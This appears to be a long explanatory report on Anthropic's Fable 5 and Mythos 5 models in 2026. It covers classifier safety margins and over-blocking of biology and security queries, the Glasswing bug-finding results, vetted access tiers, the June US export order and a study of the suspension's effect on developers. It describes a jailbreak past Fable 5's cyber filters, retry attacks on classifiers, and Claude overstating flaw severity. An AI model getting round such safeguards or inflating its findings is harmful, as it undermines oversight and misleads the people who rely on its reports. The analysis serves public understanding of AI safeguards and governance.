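Anthropic calls the blocked part of the lower two categories the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless but too similar to dangerous ones for the classifier to separate reliably. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm.

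To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose users send a million security-related requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 are useful, and Anthropic can choose among three settings.

| Margin | Dangerous requests blocked | Useful requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Useful requests lost or rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 |
| Medium | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |
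| Wide | 99.9% | 20% | 1 | 199,800 |

Moving from narrow to medium stops 90 more dangerous requests and blocks 39,960 more useful ones, or 444 for each dangerous request stopped. Moving from medium to wide stops only 9 more dangerous requests and blocks another 149,850 useful ones, or 16,650 for each dangerous request stopped. The first move is worthwhile if a missed dangerous request does more than 444 times as much harm as a blocked useful one. The second is worthwhile if it does more than 16,650 times as much harm, which might be a reasonable assumption for biological weapons but not for ordinary computer crime.

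A wide margin loses less value when the fallback is good. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80 per cent of the stronger model's, each false stop loses a fifth as much value as it would with no fallback, and the first ratio falls from 444 to about 89.

Attackers can also rephrase a blocked request and try again. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from retrying is why Anthropic keeps records for 30 days. The records can show a series of failed attempts, which a check on single requests would miss.

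Anthropic accepted more wrongly blocked queries in biology than in any other area. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI gave "What is protein?" as an example of a blocked question, and considered the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

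The losses varied widely between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The same article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the safeguards affected about 15 per cent of the tasks, roughly three times the share of ordinary sessions.

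In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, written with advice from outside experts. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its tests, mainly because the new classifier let through everyday questions about health and education. A better classifier can therefore reduce false stops without the losses that come from narrowing the margin. But Anthropic gave only a general assurance that the new version still catches dangerous requests, so the effect on missed stops is unclear.

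Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists. It says it began with a broad block because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

### What the defenders found and fixed

The restricted tier was meant to give defenders a head start. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

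Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that a later survey of partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Only some partners answered, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had fixed.

Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software more closely, because Anthropic publishes a running count of what its models find there. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

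| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had therefore patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That was up from 6 per cent (97 of 1,596) on 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced.

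VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a harsher view. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

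Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the two counts of fixes measure different things. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, while the 217 are those that the ledger lists as "fixed". The choice of count matters most for the trend, since patches rose from 421 to 629 by Anthropic's broader measure over the two months in which VulnCheck counted 15. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, and those repairs may be most of the benefit.

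VulnCheck's criticism of quality is harder to answer. Anthropic's 94.2 per cent confirmation rate covers only the sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The model also exaggerates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

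VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence against the claim that the model is dangerous. That inference is weak, because the figure covers only flaws that defenders had found and reported. Most attackers had no access to Mythos, so we can't infer from the figure what they would have found with the model.

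Human labour is the bottleneck. In May some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. By October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service offers projects free scans, but maintainers who ask for unchecked results have to sort them themselves.

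Automatic repair is not yet a dependable way around the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked an OpenAI model and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws, using the reduced filters each company grants to vetted security workers. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Results are better when people work on the repairs with AI. Patch the Planet, an effort linked to OpenAI, had 466 fixes accepted out of 2,036 potential bugs reported (23 per cent), according to the security firm Trail of Bits.

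### Who is left out

Most of the first partners were large American companies. Small security firms, independent researchers and most foreign defenders had to use public models, whose filters blocked part of their work. Vetted access also has a drawback for people who prefer to work anonymously. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the checks to the rules that make banks verify their customers, since offensive security research must now come from an account tied to a verified identity.

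The partners maintain widely used software, so a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital can't use Mythos itself. That benefit doesn't extend to a program the hospital commissioned for its own use.

Anthropic has also widened access. In August it began offering Mythos 5's abilities through other security companies' products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing with an existing vetting scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

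| Tier | Who may apply | Work covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

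Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and individual researchers can apply for the first tier, which addresses much of the complaint. Individuals need a paid account and a government ID, and may also need a live photograph.

Defense Access, the first tier, is still far from full access. Todd reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, in which Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access, the second tier, blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real therefore remains largely shut out, however well qualified. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can join the second tier, but it must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work.

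Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so foreign defenders, such as a European company that tests power grids, need the cooperation of both. The June order had already shown how fragile foreign access was, and some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before the international partners did.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests and can look for malware in compiled software without the source code. Only vetted participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme could use it, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Mierczuk and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.5 under the programme's settings, so the programme later covered a general model too. As with Mythos and Fable, the public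 could still use a capable model, and the restrictions mainly removed its help with security work.

Google restricted access to a whole model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) that the model ranked first on a general capability index in October 2026, while only selected users could access it. This approach needs no classifier and leaves outsiders nothing to jailbreak, but it also denies them the model's harmless uses. Fable 5 made such uses available from its first day.

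### How much time the restriction buys

The restriction protects little once an open-weight model can match the restricted model's capabilities, and two measurements from late 2026 suggest how soon that happens. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

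A lag of six to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. The general lag of three months would put it in early July. Both estimates are rough, but the first is the better guide because it concerns the relevant ability. The interval could be longer because Mythos Preview was ahead of the models then on public sale. It would be shorter if a rival released a similar closed model with weak filters, or if someone found a universal jailbreak or stole the weights. The classifiers against distillation are meant to lengthen the lag by making it harder for other developers to train on Fable 5's answers.

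About half a year is useful for a company that can repair its own code, as Mozilla did within weeks, but it is too short for open-source software at the present pace of review and repair. On 2 November, near the end of the estimated interval, about 88 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers had no known patch, and outside firms still had more than 31,000 candidate flaws to review. Even when a patch exists, it protects only those who install it. Restricting the model for longer would not help much, because open-weight developers would continue to catch up. With more people checking and repairing flaws, more could be fixed in the same interval.

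The lag also affects which requests a public model should block. Anthropic says it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the range of blocked requests should shrink as those models improve. When the company investigated the bypass reported in June, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. For those flaws, the safety margin denied legitimate users an ability that attackers could already get by downloading another model.

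## The US order of June 2026 that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model.

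### From a phone call to a shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that officials did not object. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the public model's filters and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

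The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 12 June, by Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, warning of civil and criminal penalties. Users lost access to the two models at about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

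| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on a government list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Nobody yet, though the controls had ended | The listed organisations, while Anthropic discussed the remaining partners with the government |
| 1 July | The public | As on 30 June |

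Less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had withdrawn a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fully shutting down a hosted model is therefore technically easy. The difficulties in June concerned who the order covered, what evidence supported it and what would end it.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

US export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese national in the same office who is not a permanent resident, the law treats that as an export to China.

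Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a hosted model. A Canadian therefore needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question, whether in Chicago or Toronto. Anthropic's foreign employees also needed one, and they might include some of the people needed to repair the filters.

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by stopping both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Users can disguise their location, and a foreign engineer in San Francisco has an American address anyway. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds the problem of products built on the models. A coding tool or an agent might send requests to Fable 5 on behalf of a foreign employee unknown to Anthropic.

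Commerce later found a more practical way to decide who could have access. In the letter of 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Checking whether an account belongs to a listed organisation is much easier than checking the nationality of everyone who uses it. Such a list in the first letter could have spared many vetted defenders a two-week interruption.

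The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific, named customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter instead applied to every foreign person in every country.

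Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to extend to a user in Canada or Britain.

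Lawyers also doubt that answering a prompt is an export, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply Commerce could make, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology because it makes distillation possible. But export rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

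Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers, such as help with tools for cyberattacks, might fit that definition. But this argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

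Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before any court had ruled on the order.

### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's case in a public post on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that makes a cyberweapon usable can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

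A source close to Anthropic denied the refusal in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company never declined to fix anything. The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic kept the models running past the deadline, but it may not have known enough to repair the flaw. It did not announce a fix until 30 June, so withdrawing the models was the only part of the demand it could have met in 90 minutes.

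In principle, Anthropic could have sent every security question to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it worked on the filter, as it already did with almost all biology questions. Lawyers, teachers and most programmers would have kept Fable 5. This would not have satisfied officials who believed that users could remove the filters entirely, but it would have been a natural first step for anyone who thought the flaw was narrow.

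In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the reported vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several weaker models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

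These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that works on easy tasks might also work on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model can do, and a comparison on easy tasks would not reveal that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The NSA reportedly reached a more worrying conclusion about the safeguards, but the government has not published the tests behind it, so Anthropic's results are the most detailed public evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, supported the company's reading. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

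Part of the disagreement was about which test to apply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes restricting a model for what it adds to abilities available elsewhere from restricting it for having a dangerous ability at all. The first test keeps restrictions rare, but it requires regulators to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to administer and lets regulators act before an ability spreads and can no longer be recalled, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic relied on the first test. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level, which suggests that the government was judging the underlying model's abilities more than the outputs in Amazon's report.

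Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including Moussouris and the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The total later passed 100. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while attackers ignored such rules, and that the bypass had only let the model review code for security flaws, which other models could also do.

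The signatories went further than Anthropic by calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the signatories are right, neither the order nor Anthropic's decision to reserve Mythos for vetted partners prevented much harm.

### Why Mythos 5 went too

Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which a hole in Fable 5's filters does not explain, because Anthropic had vetted Mythos 5's users and deliberately given them fewer filters. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, describe an earlier dispute over those users. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having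 ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The news site Semafor reported a related suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If worries about particular partners did drive the Mythos part of the order, closing those partners' accounts would have addressed the worries without cutting off everyone else.

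Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Such suspicions are hard to confirm or dismiss when the government keeps its reasons for an order private, which is a practical argument for publishing them.

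### Who checked the decision

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement by letter without their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. For technical assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

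Officials may well have been studying Mythos for months, but their review of Amazon's specific finding had to be quick. The demand to withdraw the models came less than a day after Jassy spoke with the Treasury secretary.

Four members of Congress from both parties had questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They noted that the power to control emerging technologies comes with its own requirements for interagency review and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had followed them. Kessler's answer addressed the usual practice for "is informed" letters, not whether Commerce had met those requirements. The members also asked who could restore access, by what criteria and on what timetable. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed selected organisations access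 to Mythos 5 again.

### The terms of return

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the listed partners, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. His letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. Neither letter, as published, contained a measurable standard that Anthropic had met. Anthropic's own account is clearer about what the company did in the meantime.

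The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. Since weaker models could already do what the technique had made possible, the direct security gain was probably small, while the extra false stops affected programmers worldwide. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with a shutdown supposedly prompted by the weakness of the old ones.

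Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to any later model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. Anthropic staff will help the officials test both. The company will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for joint research. These promises address a weakness that the June episode exposed. If officials test the filters before release, a dispute over a bypass can delay a launch instead of cutting off people who have started to depend on the model.

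Anthropic also proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Software security already has a standard scale for the severity of flaws, but developers and governments had none for jailbreaks. The draft grades jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
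| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work | Already public |

Reviewers score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and class the jailbreak as informational, or CJS-0 (for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level for reasons the scores miss, such as a flaw that will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

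Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

The draft therefore adopts the first of Hoefer's two tests. If reviewers accept Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, Amazon's technique is CJS-0, however easy it was to use. One gap in the method is that a technique tried only on easy tasks gets zero for capability gain, and the scoring ends before anyone considers its breadth. Reviewers would first have to test it on hard tasks, and the public evidence in June included no such tests. The draft would give officials and developers a shared vocabulary for the next dispute, but it does not specify a level at which a government should restrict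 a model.

### GPT-5.6 and the limits of Executive Order 14409

While Anthropic negotiated, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next models, the GPT-5.6 series. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for about a month. On 26 June it released them to only about 20 partners, with the government approving each one, which was stricter than the company had expected (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

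OpenAI objected to making this the norm, arguing that it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, and that OpenAI scheduled general release for 9 July. The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the selected partners, nearly as long as Fable 5's absence. The delay was less disruptive because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's existing customers kept the models they already used.

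OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The formal framework for such cooperation is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. It directs federal agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks and to create a scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The scheme covers models above a threshold of advanced cyber ability. Officials and developers can also use it to choose trusted partners for early access. An earlier plan proposed 90 days, but the president dropped it after industry leaders warned that it would slow American companies relative to China.

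The order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). R Street reads this as a ban on such requirements and accuses the administration of breaking it ten days later. But the wording only prevents officials from using that section of the order to create a licensing system. It does not limit their powers under other laws, including export law. The Fable letter probably did not contradict the order's text, although it contradicted the policy behind it.

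The export powers put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary scheme. Asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. A developer can decline early testing, but once customers are using its model, it risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. A bill introduced in July proposed such powers.

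### The effect on buyers

William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, describes the older version of this problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Controls that are too weak let rivals gain military advantages, while overly strict ones deprive American companies of the revenue that funds their next generation of products and lead foreign buyers to develop or choose alternatives, as happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Reinsch doubts that there is a right answer, and he does not expect technical safeguards to provide one, because no fix is permanent. He advises concentrating on staying ahead.

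R Street thinks the way the government carried out the June order made the second danger worse. It showed that the government could withdraw an American model at any time without saying why, which gives other countries a motive to build their own. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, said customers would now expect future models from OpenAI and Google to carry the same risk of a government cutoff. After the reversal, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global AI governance.

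These were forecasts, made within weeks of the order, and a short interruption may not make a large company change suppliers. But a foreign buyer who wants protection against a repeat gains little by moving from one American developer to another, since the same officials can restrict both. An open-weight model offers that protection. One example is Kimi, a Chinese model that Stamos and the other signatories named as capable of the same kind of code review.

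## What users lost: two natural experiments

Forecasts about foreign buyers will take years to check, but the immediate losses from a shutdown are easier to study. Authorities in two countries have cut people off from an AI service at short notice, and researchers have compared those people's work before, during and after the cutoff. Economists call such events natural experiments. Because the people affected did not choose the change, researchers can analyse it somewhat like a planned trial.

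The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose developers who lose a model complete 94 per cent of their tasks before a shutdown and 90 per cent during it. Over the same weeks, the rate among developers who never used the model falls from 92 to 91 per cent. The first rate falls by 4 percentage points and the second by 1, so the estimated effect of the shutdown is a fall of 3 points. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown.

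### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, under the US export order, and restored it on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied the gap using public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Developers propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and someone with permission accepts it by merging it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a credit line naming the model that helped, which allowed Hua to see which developers were using which models.

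Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used the weaker Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

| Phase | Dates | Share of Claude-credited requests naming Fable 5 | Share of all requests merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | None | 92.7% |
| Available | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspended | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
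| Restored | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

Both columns cover the 297 Fable 5 users. During the suspension, 74.6 per cent of their credited requests listed Opus 4.8. The merge rate fell when Fable 5 was suspended and fell further after it came back, so the raw figures alone are weak evidence about the model.

Hua's statistical model treats the chance that a request is merged within seven days as the sum of the developer's usual rate, an effect of the calendar day and an effect of the phase. The first term controls for lasting differences between developers, and the second controls for anything that affected everyone on that date. After these adjustments, let *b*₁ be the difference in the Fable 5 users' merge rate between the first three days and the suspension, and let *b*₃ be the difference between the two weeks after the model returned and the suspension. The effect of access is the average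 of the two, (*b*₁ + *b*₃) / 2.

By this measure, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect and with a gain of about 4 points. Hua also compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is not significantly different from zero but is further from zero than the main estimate. Any real effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

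The developers didn't slow down either. Each opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts, so they show only that work did not collapse.

A second analysis covered developers who chose to move to a newer Claude model in 2026. Across five such upgrades, involving 1,208 developers, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, the number of requests merged per week rose by 2.4 per cent compared with developers who did not switch (−4.9 to +10.2 per cent). The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software problems. Because these developers chose when to switch, the evidence is weaker than it would be from a forced change, but the larger sample gives a narrower interval for the merge rate.

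Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work the older model can already do. In a survey Anthropic published in December 2025, its engineers said they mainly delegated tasks that were easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. That survey predates Fable 5, and people may delegate harder tasks as models improve.

### What a merged request can and cannot reveal

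About 92 per cent of requests were merged during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only about 8 points. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would have meant merging about half of the requests that otherwise failed. The study therefore rules out a large change in the merge rate, but not a useful reduction in failures.

Merging was also a weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, not how long the work took, how hard it was, or how much correction the model's code needed.

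The sample is also narrow. It covers public code by people who adopted a new model within three days. Hua's method also requires merged Claude Code requests to name the model in their description, and only about 1 per cent do. While Fable 5 was first available, 14 per cent of all the requests these developers opened named it. During the suspension, about 7 per cent of their requests had a Claude credit line. Hua could not see which agent, if any, had helped with the rest, so some developers may have taken their harder work to a rival company. When Hua recalculated the effect using all their requests, it was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but the low share of visible Fable 5 use pulls that figure towards zero.

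The main estimate also counts every request equally, so heavy users influence it more. When Hua included all requests and weighted each developer equally, the effect was +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). This was the only statistically significant result among nearly twenty versions of the suspension analysis, so it could be due to chance, but a typical developer may have lost somewhat more than the main estimate.

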